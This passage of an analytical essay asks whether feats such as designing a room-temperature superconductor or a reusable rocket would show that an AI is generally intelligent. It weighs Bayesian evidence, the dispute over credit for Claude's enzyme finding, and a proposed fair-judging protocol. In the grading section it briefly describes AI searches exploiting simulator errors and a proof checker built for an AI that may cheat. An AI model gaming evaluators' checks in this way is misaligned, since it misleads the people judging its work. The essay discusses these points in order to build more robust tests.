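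Many future systems will probably combine a general model with narrow tools. Adaptyv Bio, a biotechnology company, describes a setup in which a general model plans a project, specialist models design the molecules and an automated laboratory tests them. If such a combination found a superconductor, the specialist models might account for nearly all of the success. Researchers could test this by replacing the general model with a simple script that runs the same tools in a fixed order. If the script also found the material, the general model would have added little.

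### How much one success should change your mind

Bayes' theorem shows how much a success should raise your confidence that a system is an AGI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that you think there is a 0.3 chance that a new AI system is an AGI. An AGI would have a 0.2 chance of managing a certain feat, and a narrow system would have a 0.05 chance.

The chance that the system is an AGI and succeeds is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The chance that it is narrow and succeeds is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. If you then learn that it succeeded, the probability that it is an AGI is

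0.06 / (0.06 + 0.035) = 0.63

If the system fails, the same method gives 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.665) = 0.27, which is barely lower than the starting probability, because most AGIs in this example would fail too.

These results depend heavily on how good narrow systems are at the feat. The table keeps the starting probability at 0.3 and the AGI's chance of success at 0.2:

| Narrow system's chance of success | Probability of AGI after success | Probability of AGI after failure |
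|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

If narrow systems do as well as AGIs at a task, success at it is not evidence for or against general intelligence, and if they do better, success is evidence against it. For example, if an anonymous online chess player beat the world champion in every game, you would conclude that the player was a chess program.

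The bottom row is less plausible if both systems have the same resources, since an AGI could write and run a narrow search program. That outcome could be realistic for the superconductor if the narrow system had far more computing power or private data from thousands of experiments.

For success to raise the probability that a system is an AGI from 0.3 to 0.95, an AGI would have to be about 44 times as likely to succeed as a narrow system. If the AGI's chance is 0.2, the narrow system's chance would have to be below about 1 in 200. Nobody knows a narrow system's true chance at any of the four feats. Calling success strictly sufficient means claiming that this chance is zero, which is a very strong claim about software that doesn't exist yet.

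The conclusion also depends on the starting probability that the system is an AGI. If you already know that it is a program for searching through crystals, you might start at 0.001. A success that is four times as likely for an AGI as for a system that isn't one raises this only to about 0.004. You can therefore learn more from a description of how the system works than from the feat.

### Would all four be enough?

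One could reply that a specialised system might manage one of these feats but not all four. In the first example, an AGI was four times as likely to succeed as a narrow system. If the feats are independent, an AGI is 16 times as likely to achieve two of them, and seeing both succeed raises the probability that the system is an AGI from 0.3 to 0.87. Four successes are 256 times as likely from an AGI and raise that probability to 0.99.

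This is a good reply, because success at all four feats is much harder to explain without general intelligence than one brilliant result. But requiring all four would be far too strict a test. If an AGI had an independent 0.2 chance of achieving each feat, only one AGI in 625 would achieve them all.

The calculation also fails if the successes aren't independent. A company could build four specialised programs and put them behind one chat window. Suppose half of the narrow systems that manage one feat also manage a second, because the same company prepared for both, and so do half of the AGIs that manage one. The chance of two successes is then 0.1 for an AGI and 0.025 for a narrow system. The AGI is still four times as likely to succeed, so the second feat leaves the probability at 0.63.

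Chollet makes a similar complaint about benchmarks that combine many tasks. Developers know all the tasks in advance, so they can prepare for each one separately. The list of four feats is public too. A fifth problem that the developers didn't know would be on the test, such as a desalination plant or a harbour crane, might therefore be better evidence of generality than the third or fourth feat on the list.

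### Who made the discovery?

All these calculations assume that the AI did the work, and a dispute in biology shows how hard this can be to establish. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on 23 September 2026, says Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which reads RNA and makes matching DNA. Its gene is found in viruses that infect bacteria, beside a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The system, which Anthropic called ART, looks somewhat like CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

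*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 known reverse transcriptases over roughly 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent noticed the repeats, counted them, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Anthropic's researchers then made the system in their laboratory and confirmed that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, so the claimed discovery was the repeats and a partner gene. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

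Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had studied the same systems for four years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the group had noticed the repeats more than a year earlier but hadn't published the finding. It had used Claude for years, and Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes. Both groups had also analysed the same data from a 2022 experiment. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biologists had no access to them.

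One of at least three possible explanations is that Claude found the pattern independently. The agents were searching public DNA databases, where anyone who looked could have found it. elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* overlooks this when it describes Mestre's private drafts as the only possible source of the model's information. Such a rediscovery would still be an achievement, as it was with the Maya site.

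Alternatively, Mestre's work may have entered Claude's training data. Such contamination would make the result much weaker evidence of reasoning. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his unpublished work, and Mestre says he can't demonstrate that it did.

Mestre finds it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists knew more and guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. They gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases to start from, which could have brought the search close to its answer if the examples were well chosen. The Irish Times notes that the scientists didn't describe their exact prompts. Scripps News reports that Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that AI is good at finding a needle in a haystack and at "grunt work when orchestrated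 by experts in the field". He also noted that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists.

Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed by the agents' independence. They had to judge for themselves what was interesting in the data, which he called a real shift from analysing a dataset on request. He and Finkelstein could both be right, because an AI can show some judgement of its own within a search that experts have set up very well.

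Both sides have something to gain. Anthropic is preparing to sell its shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Mestre wants recognition for his work and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that covers the enzymes. Each interest is a reason to want records rather than assurances, though neither shows who is right.

Uncredited help makes success at the engineering test weaker evidence of general intelligence. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that a system is an AGI before the test, and that without help an AGI would succeed with probability 0.2 and a narrow system with probability 0.05. Success would then raise the probability that the system is an AGI to 0.63. If expert guidance raises the chance of success to 0.3 for an AGI and 0.15 for a narrow system, success would raise that probability to only 0.46.

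To settle how much people guided Claude, Anthropic would have to release the complete prompts, the data as the agents received it, and every message people sent during the search. It would also have to explain who chose the five examples and what they already knew about the enzymes. The record should include abandoned searches, because if the team had tried 30 sets of instructions and reported only the best result, people would have done part of the selecting.

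Those documents wouldn't rule out contamination. An independent examiner would also need to search Claude's training data for Mestre's unpublished text and DNA sequences. The examiner could also give the same instructions to an older model whose training ended before Mestre's group noticed the repeats. If the older model found ART too, a leak wouldn't be needed to explain the discovery. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, since the older model might just be worse at biology. Repeating the search with five randomly chosen examples would test whether the original examples had revealed the answer.

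Anthropic has published more about human input in *Claude accelerates protein design*, which describes how Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets, with success rates from 0% to 90% depending on the target. The company says that people did little beyond writing the initial prompt, and it links to that prompt, so outsiders can at least judge how much help the prompt contained.

A rocket project would need a much longer record, covering years of messages, meetings and test reports. The AI's developers would have to keep it from the first day, because engineers who have worked with an AI for five years are unlikely to remember who first suspected a fault in the fuel pump.

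## Would failure show that an AI is not generally intelligent?

Failure would usually show very little, because no person can do any of the four feats alone. People are generally intelligent, so failing a test that every person would fail can't show that an AI falls short of human-level intelligence.

Those who consider the feats necessary for AGI argue that humans design rockets and an AGI should match human abilities, so an AI that can't design a rocket isn't an AGI. But designing a rocket takes an organisation, so the argument works only if its supporters can justify comparing one AI with thousands of engineers.

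Musk founded SpaceX in 2002, according to Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX's Pre-IPO Financials*, and the company landed its first Falcon 9 booster 13 years later. In 2025 it spent $3 billion on research and development for Starship, its newer rocket, according to *The SpaceX IPO filing is filled with AI bets* (2026). If half of that paid for staff who cost $300,000 each, about 5,000 people worked on it. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has more than 1,000 employees and hasn't finished SPARC, which is not a power plant. It is harder to count the people who work on a humanoid robot, but OpenAI used about 100 just to produce training data with robot arms. Engineers have been working on human-like hands since at least 2008.

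A project that employs 5,000 people for ten years takes 50,000 person-years, or 1,250 careers of 40 years each. A lone engineer who knew everything about rockets would still fail because they lacked time, not intelligence.

### Comparing an AI with an organisation

One reply is that an AI should compete with organisations because, unlike a person, it can work as an organisation. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can copy an AI perfectly, including everything it has learned, so they could train one valve specialist and then run 500 copies of it.

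An AI can also be copied quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. A company could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours if it took computers away from other work, or within weeks if it had to install new ones.

This is a good reply to the problem of time, but not to the problem of skill. If an AI has only the abilities of an average adult, 5,000 copies are like 5,000 average adults, most of whom have never studied engineering and would have to learn it first. Some humans do learn it, so an AI that never could would lack an important human ability. But a much cheaper test could reveal that inability to learn.

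Copies may also make the same mistakes. Suppose ten engineers review a fuel pump, and each has a 30% chance of missing a certain fault. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it about once in 170,000 reviews. Ten identical copies of an AI, each with the same 30% chance, might all miss it for the same reason, so the chance that all ten miss it could still be 30%. A group of copies can therefore do worse than a human team even if each copy is as good as each human.

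The result could depend on the price of computing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The same AI could fail the test now because nobody will pay to run enough copies, and pass in 2032 without becoming more intelligent.

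Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, seems to separate the two standards. Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that Huang made this claim in March, using an interviewer's definition of AGI as an AI that could build a company worth $1 billion. In the same interview he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Few researchers accept that definition, and Huang sells chips to AI companies. But his two statements are consistent, because a system could be an AGI by some definition and still be hopeless at what a large organisation does.

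It is also unclear which organisation the AI should match. SpaceX can build a reusable rocket but has never built a fusion plant. Humanity as a whole has managed only the rocket, so an AGI that had to do all four feats would have to achieve more than humanity has so far.

### Matching everything that human minds have achieved

Supporters of the test could reply that AGI should match the full range of human achievement, rather than what a typical person can do. Some people have produced general relativity and reusable rockets, so a general artificial mind should be able to produce such things too.

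Great achievements depend on accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, told Scientific American that schoolchildren now learn to program, which people a few hundred years ago couldn't have done, but that today's children aren't necessarily more intelligent than people were then.

In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could get a rocket to the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before any rocket reached space (Epoch AI, *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, 2026). He would have failed the engineering test then, though he understood rockets better than almost anyone alive.

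His excuse doesn't fully apply to a modern AI, which can read about decades of rocket engineering that didn't exist in 1903. It still applies to the superconductor, since nobody has the knowledge needed to design one. This second reply therefore supports only one of the four feats, the reusable rocket.

### Does this make it a test of superintelligence?

If the AI has to match an organisation, the engineering test requires much more than AGI in the usual sense, though not necessarily ASI. Genewein and colleagues use AGI for a system with roughly the intelligence of the median human. They use ASI for a system that, in virtually every field, reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It should also be about ten times as fast.

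Such a group of experts could probably build a reusable booster, since SpaceX landed one in 2015, and an ASI should be able to do the same. But an AI that could only design a rocket would fall far short of ASI, because it would match an organisation in just one field. Genewein and colleagues place a system that works at expert level, but no higher, across a broad range of tasks between AGI and ASI. An AI that could do every design job at a rocket company probably belongs there too. Musk reportedly complained that Hassabis's Einstein test describes ASI. The same complaint about the engineering test would be reasonable, if slightly exaggerated.

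A group of copies can also be far more capable than any one of them. If 5,000 copies design a rocket together, the group has done something that no person can do, while each copy may be no better than one good engineer. Anyone who says the AI must pass to count as AGI has to decide whether "the AI" means one copy or all 5,000. The requirement is much too strict for one copy, and a failure by all 5,000 might show only that they were badly organised.

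### What the main definitions imply

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's AGI levels, describes a simple way to show that a system is not an AGI at a given level: identifying tasks that "people can typically do" but the system can't do adequately. People can't typically design a fusion plant, so failing to design one doesn't rule an AI out. Failing at a task people can typically do, such as planning a week's meals, would be a better reason to rule it out.

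The definition in OpenAI's charter is economic. It describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Together with two definitions based on mental abilities, this gives four different standards:

| Definition | Whom the AI must match | What failing at the four feats would show |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" level | The median skilled adult, at most cognitive tasks | Little about one copy, rather more about a company of copies |
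| Hendrycks and colleagues | One well-educated adult | Almost nothing, because specialist know-how doesn't count |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with a secondary education, in ten mental faculties | Little, unless someone traces the failure to a weak faculty |
| OpenAI's charter | Humans, at most economically valuable work | Little, because the feats are a tiny part of all work |

The definition in the first row, from Morris and colleagues, compares an AI only with people who have the relevant skill. A Competent AGI might therefore be as good at valves as the median valve designer and as good at welding methods as the median welding engineer, a range no human has. Copies of such an AI could fill most of the design jobs at a rocket company, so it would be surprising if they failed for years despite having plenty of money. But the definition covers only "most" cognitive tasks, and rocket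 engineering could be among the exceptions. Morris and colleagues suspect that the right pass mark for a full set of tasks is very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too.

"Levels of AGI" proposes defining AGI by a system's potential rather than its deployment, because legal and social obstacles can stop people from using a capable system. By that standard, failing to get a launch licence doesn't count against an AI that has designed a good rocket, although nobody can be sure the design is good until the rocket flies.

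Like most definitions of AGI, theirs doesn't require physical skills. A supporter of the engineering test might object, with some justification, that researchers left those skills out because machines were bad at them. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky had predicted machines that could both read Shakespeare and grease a car. But ordinary people can grease a car, so this history is a reason to add ordinary physical tasks to a test of AGI rather than feats like building a fusion plant.

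Morris and colleagues also count knowing when to ask for help as an ability that an AGI needs. Suppose an AI admits after a month that it can't design the turbine blades and asks for a specialist. It has failed the strictest version of the feat but shown better judgement than an AI that confidently delivers bad blades.

Hendrycks and colleagues set a very different standard from rocket design. One of their sample science questions is what net force acts on a 2 kg object moving at a constant 3 m/s. (The answer is zero.) An AI could get every such question right and know nothing about fuel pumps. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude specialised, economically valuable know-how because they want to measure human-level AI rather than what they call "economy-level" AI.

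Their test can still help explain why an engineering project failed. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57% overall but got 0 of the 10 points for storing new long-term memories. An engineer with that weakness would forget last month's failed experiment and might repeat it. This would be a serious gap in general intelligence, but memory tests can detect it without an engineering project.

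Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties include learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They compare an AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and they think an AI that lags behind humans in even one faculty lacks human generality. This rule is strict, but it demands something quite different from the four feats. Someone at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties still couldn't design a fusion plant alone. Burnell and colleagues also want tasks that isolate each faculty, so that a low score has a clear cause, but a rocket could crash because of a weakness in almost any of the ten, or because of faulty bolts.

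Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's demanding definition with their "Exceptional" level, at which a system performs as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults. But an AI could reach that level in medicine, law, teaching and most other work and still fail at all four feats. OpenAI's charter doesn't specify whether "humans" means individuals or companies, and failure would be stronger evidence against general intelligence if it means companies.

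Kahn also writes that OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. That definition might include a narrow search program that found a room-temperature superconductor and exclude an AI that was an excellent engineer but too expensive for anyone to hire. OpenAI now seems to put less weight on AGI than it did in 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

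Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejects all such definitions. She told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", because different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. If she is right, failure in a ten-year project might show that an AI plans badly, but it wouldn't show that the AI also learns badly.

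### Limits that intelligence can't remove

Even an AI much more intelligent than any organisation could fail because the physical world is slow. Genewein and colleagues note that AI may propose ideas at digital speed, but confirming them requires physical experiments. Chemical reactions take time, heavy objects are slow to move, and some systems are too complex to simulate accurately.

Suppose a fusion project needs six years of design followed by nine years of construction and testing. If an AI does the design work 100 times faster, that part takes about three weeks, but the whole project still takes just over nine years. Thinking even faster would save at most three more weeks, though the AI could save more time by choosing a plant that is easier to build or needs fewer tests. If the judges allowed five years, they would probably fail every AI, including an ASI.

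More laboratories speed up some experiments but not others. If it takes a week to make and measure one possible superconductor, a single laboratory needs 19 years for 1,000 candidates, while 100 laboratories need ten weeks. Rocket flights can't all run at once because engineers use each one to improve the next. Starship first reached orbit on its 14th flight. If a project needed 14 flights and each took two months to prepare, the flights alone would take more than two years, however quickly the AI studied the results.

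Money is another limit. SpaceX spent $930 million developing Starship in the first quarter of 2026, or about $10 million a day. An AI with a perfect design may still fail if it can't raise such sums, or if a regulator hasn't approved its fusion plant by the deadline. The superconductor may be impossible for any AI, however capable.

Before treating a failure as evidence that an AI is not generally intelligent, we need to know how long a generally intelligent AI ought to take. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, thinks almost nobody is working on questions like this. It wants researchers to define a technology precisely, state their assumptions about the AI, and estimate the time or resources the AI would need to build it. The assumptions should include how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control.

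Suppose 10,000 AI engineers, each as good as a human professional, are developing a reusable rocket, and their factory can build one rocket every three months. If the design needs eight test flights, each with a new rocket, the programme will take at least two years. Making the AIs 100 times faster would hardly change this, while doubling the factory's speed would save a year. Failure after six months would therefore be uninformative, but failure after ten years with a working factory would be quite strong evidence that these AIs lacked some ability that human rocket engineers have.

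Epoch AI found only one public analysis of this kind, by Damon Binder. He designed a simple solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and calculated that it could double in size within weeks. Physical limits may therefore be much looser when AI can choose a simple design and has robots to build it. But none of the four feats is nearly as simple as making a solar panel, and the humanoid feat is to create the kind of robot that would do the building.

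Epoch AI argues that even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, people can still calculate what a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could do. If those AIs could build something within a few years, smarter AIs presumably could too. Smarter AIs might also succeed where the expert-level ones would fail, by finding a shortcut that the others would miss. The estimates are therefore better evidence that a smarter AI should have succeeded than that its failure was excusable.

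Failure is most informative when nearly every AGI would succeed. In the earlier Bayesian example, failure barely changed the probability that the system was an AGI, because most AGIs would have failed too. Suppose instead that the task is to redesign a leaking valve, and that an AGI would succeed with probability 0.95 and a system that is not an AGI with probability 0.3. Failure would then lower the probability of AGI from 0.30 to about 0.03, which makes the valve a much better test than a fusion plant for ruling out general intelligence.

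### The cost of requiring all four

Requiring all four feats makes a capable system much more likely to fail the test. If such a system had an independent 50% chance of achieving each feat in the time allowed, it would achieve all four with probability 0.5^4, or about 6%, so the test would wrongly reject about 94% of such systems.

| Chance at each feat | At least one | At least two | At least three | All four |
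|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 69% | 31% | 6% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 97% | 82% | 41% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 99.6% | 95% | 66% |

Even a system with a 90% chance at each feat would fail the full test about a third of the time. A system would need about an 84% chance at each to have an even chance of passing. As far as anyone knows, nobody has close to that chance of designing a room-temperature superconductor.

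The chances of success at the four feats may not be independent, because a rich backer would help with all of them. Suppose half of the capable systems have such a backer and a 90% chance at each feat, while the other half have little money and a 10% chance. The average chance at each feat is still 50%, but now 33% of the systems pass the full test. Nearly all of those that pass have a rich backer, so among capable systems the result depends mostly on funding.

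Dropping the superconductor would remove the risk that one of the feats is impossible. A system with an independent 50% chance of achieving each of the other three would achieve all of them only 12.5% of the time. If it needed just two of the three, it would pass half the time.

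## How could the test be run and judged fairly?

A fair test needs a way to mark designs that have no answer key. It also needs rules that stop an AI's developers from supplying the judgement themselves or showing only their best attempt. Mathematicians already face these problems when they test AI on unsolved questions, though a proof is much easier to check than a machine.

### Three ways to mark a design

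Judges can ask experts to review a design package, run the design through a simulator, or have somebody build it and test it.

| Method | Cost and delay | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Days or weeks of specialists' time | Reviewers miss a gap in confident, detailed work |
| Simulation | Minutes to weeks of computing | The design exploits an error in the simulator |
| Physical validation | Weeks to decades, and up to billions of dollars | A lucky success, a faulty measurement or a badly built copy |

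Experts can disagree or be misled even about mathematical proofs. In February 2026 OpenAI tried ten problems from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI on research questions they have solved but not published. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company first believed its answer to the second problem was probably correct, but later concluded it was wrong. In the next round, referees graded 39 AI proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) excluded the proofs from one error-prone system, leaving about 30, and kept only the 16 on which the referees agreed.

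*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI proofs often handled routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest ones. A rocket design with the same fault might include detailed drawings of every bracket but only one vague sentence about the seal that keeps the oxygen in, so reviewers should probably check the hardest parts first.

Simulators, which EngDesign uses to mark its tasks, are faster and more consistent. But an AI that tries many designs will tend to choose ones that the simulator overrates, even if it isn't trying to cheat. Suppose 1,000 pump designs are equally good, and the simulator's error for each is random, with a standard deviation of 5%. The top-scoring design will look about 16% better than it is. With ten designs, it would look only about 8% better, so a longer search makes the winner's score less trustworthy.

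Some simulator errors are much worse than random ones because the AI can exploit them. If the simulator treats the pump's shaft as perfectly rigid, the AI can keep thinning the shaft to save weight. A real pump built to that design would shake itself apart, even though the simulated one runs perfectly. Judges can reduce this risk by scoring the design with a second simulator, written by different people, that the AI has never used, but this won't help if both simulators leave out vibration.

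A physical test would reveal the vibration, but a single test can also mislead. A rocket that fails half the time has an even chance of passing a one-flight test and about one chance in 1,000 of passing a ten-flight test. A good design can also fail because somebody welded a pipe badly, so inspectors have to confirm that the builders followed the instructions. Since building is expensive, it makes sense to use reviewers and simulators to reject bad designs first, then build only the designs that remain.

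### How mathematicians use unsolved problems

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduced a benchmark called Open Problems, which began with 14 questions that mathematicians had tried and failed to answer. A program checks each proposed solution. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular set of symmetries. No known technique could find one, but a computer can quickly check a candidate. Some engineering problems are also easier to check than to solve. For example, a customer can measure the thrust of an engine they couldn't have designed.

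Reliable verifiers are hard to write. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the benchmark grew to 50 problems in July 2026, and Epoch removed two others because their verifiers wouldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Some of the remaining problems may have no solution of the required kind.

Epoch's second benchmark of unsolved problems avoids special verifiers by requiring formal proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the benchmark's 68 conjectures, which Bloom selected for interest and difficulty from the 652 open problems on his website about Paul Erdős. The AI must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The checker is designed for an AI that may cheat, so it rejects, for example, a proof that redefines a term to make the conjecture trivially true.

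Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra's run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports that Astra solved five conjectures when Epoch made further attempts, some with larger budgets. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solution.

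A fixed budget can fail if the software uses the wrong prices. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software charged it at an older model's rate, which was about half the real one. This let Astra spend almost twice as much as intended, and it disproved one of the conjectures for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left that success out of the official score. They acknowledge that the correction is imperfect, because Astra might have worked differently with accurate information about its budget.

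By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a huge release of mathematics by OpenAI, which didn't work under Epoch's rules, so the increase doesn't mean that AI got eight times better in two months. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and that the release covers 372. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of those, or about 234, which is 6% of the problems attempted. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release.

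### Why a power plant is harder to check than a proof

A power plant design can't be checked from its documents alone, as a formal proof can. Each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which a computer can apply without knowing anything about the world. A design package makes claims about steel, plasma and welding, so reading the drawings isn't enough to find out whether a reactor wall will last ten years.

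Mathematical proofs sometimes take a lot of work to prepare before they can be checked easily. When OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, the argument was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

Lean also checks only the statement it is given. As SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Engineering customers face the same difficulty. A rocket could meet every written requirement and still ruin its satellites if nobody specified how much vibration a satellite can survive.

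Formal proofs have another advantage over the superconductor feat. An AI can succeed on one of Erdős's conjectures even if the conjecture is false, by disproving it. But if no material superconducts at room temperature and ambient pressure, an AI would fail the test even if it correctly suspected this, because it would have no practical way to prove it.

### A protocol for the superconductor

No standard procedure for the engineering test seems to exist. The protocol below is a proposal based on the experience of these mathematicians and the problems of grading designs, and its budgets, thresholds and points are only examples. The superconductor is a good feat to start with because a sample can be small and other laboratories can check a claim of superconductivity at ordinary pressure, as they did with LK-99.

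The organisers would first set the requirements. The material must have zero resistance and expel magnetic fields at 293 K and ordinary pressure, in a sample at least a millimetre across, and must still do so after 30 days at room temperature. The organisers would also state in advance which kinds of success deserve less credit. Epoch did this for Open Problems, listing solutions that rely on an overlooked earlier result or come mostly from an enormous computer search. Without such a list, people could invent excuses or exceptions once they knew who had won.

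Each entrant could get, for example, two years, $20 million and 500 trial samples from a laboratory that makes whatever recipe it receives. The cost of computing, failed attempts and any extra copies of the AI would count toward the $20 million, with computing priced at rates the organisers fix before the start. This rule matters because companies can spend a great deal on one result. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and "millions of dollars" on a single famous problem about the flow of fluids.

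The organisers should run the AI themselves and log all human input. In First Proof's first round, participants ran their own systems. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and that for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. In the second round, Abouzaid and colleagues ran every system, allowed no human interaction after entering the problems, and published the logs.

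Technicians in a laboratory project can't stay that silent, because they have to tell the AI what happened. They could report measurements on a fixed form and record everything else they say. Advice such as "try less copper" should reduce the score, but a result such as "the powder turned green" should not. Some cases will still be unclear. In September 2026 Epoch added a "human + AI" label for problems that people had solved by actively directing an AI. An author of one solution had earlier said that it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning.

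Three general AI systems would compete against three teams of materials scientists with the same time, money and laboratory access. Three more entries would use only specialised search software, to show how far a system can get without generality. The nine entries would cost $180 million in total, which is a lot for a test but less than the $300 million that investors gave Periodic Labs. The human teams would probably all fail to make a superconductor that works at room temperature, so judges would have to compare partial progress.

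When an entrant is ready, it submits a recipe and a predicted critical temperature. The organisers publish an encrypted copy before any outside laboratory starts work, so nobody can later change the prediction or dispute when the entrant made it. *First Proof* (2026) similarly posted encrypted answers to its first ten problems before releasing the solutions.

Three independent laboratories then make and measure the material. Suppose a laboratory has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting that a dud superconducts, and a 70% chance of successfully making and confirming a real superconductor. The organisers have to choose how many laboratories must agree:

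| Rule | Chance that a dud passes | Chance that a real superconductor passes |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, working alone | 5% | 70% |
| All three must confirm | 0.01% | 34% |
| At least two of three must confirm | 0.7% | 78% |

Requiring all three would reject most real superconductors because they are difficult to make. Requiring two out of three is better than relying on a single laboratory in both respects. These figures hold only if the laboratories make independent mistakes, but an impurity that the recipe produces might fool all of them. That is one reason to insist on magnetic expulsion as well as zero resistance. The organisers could also mix in recipes for known superconductors and for materials known not to superconduct, without telling the laboratories which is which. Abouzaid and colleagues took a similar precaution by giving the AI systems animal names, so the referees couldn't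 tell which system had written each proof.

Finally, the protocol needs points for partial progress, since otherwise every entrant might score zero:

| Best confirmed result at ordinary pressure | Points |
|---|---|
| A new material with the predicted structure | 10 |
| A new superconductor at any temperature | 20 |
| Superconducts above 77 K, where liquid nitrogen can cool it | 40 |
| Beats the record of 151 K | 70 |
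| Meets the full specification at 293 K | 100 |

Only the last row is the feat itself, but the others would show whether an AI was ahead of the human teams. A false claim should lose points, because checking it takes months of work at three laboratories. First Proof introduced negative scores in its third round to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. If a correct claim of room-temperature superconductivity earns 100 points and a false one loses 100, a system can expect to gain points by making the claim only if the chance of being right is above 50%. A 300-point penalty raises that threshold to 75%.

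### Why the protocol breaks down for a fusion plant

The organisers could write requirements for a fusion plant just as easily. The plant might have to deliver 400 MW of net electricity, make all its own tritium and run for five years. But if construction took nine years, the verdict would come 14 years after the AI finished its design, by which time the AI would be largely obsolete.

Replication would be far too expensive. If a fusion plant cost $5 billion, having three groups build the same design would cost $15 billion, and building a human team's design for comparison would add at least $5 billion.

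It would also be very hard to keep human judgement out of the test. During nine years of construction, suppliers would fail to deliver parts, welders would find joints they couldn't reach, and regulators would demand changes. The AI could propose solutions to all these problems, but human engineers would have to decide which ones were safe enough to build. Those decisions would make the plant partly the engineers' design, and the log of their advice would be enormous.

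Expert review and simulation could rule out a plant design that breeds too little tritium or has no room for repair robots. But they couldn't confirm that a plausible design would work, because they require data on neutron damage that nobody has. Judges therefore can't yet fairly assess a whole fusion plant, unless they are willing to wait for someone to build one for other reasons.

### Keeping out old answers

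An AI can't copy a complete answer to an unsolved problem, but it may still copy most of one. According to Scientific American, experts complained that two of the results OpenAI announced for Astra in August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. One result concerned how tightly balls can be packed in spaces of very many dimensions. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarising his research. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade, and it later corrected that description.

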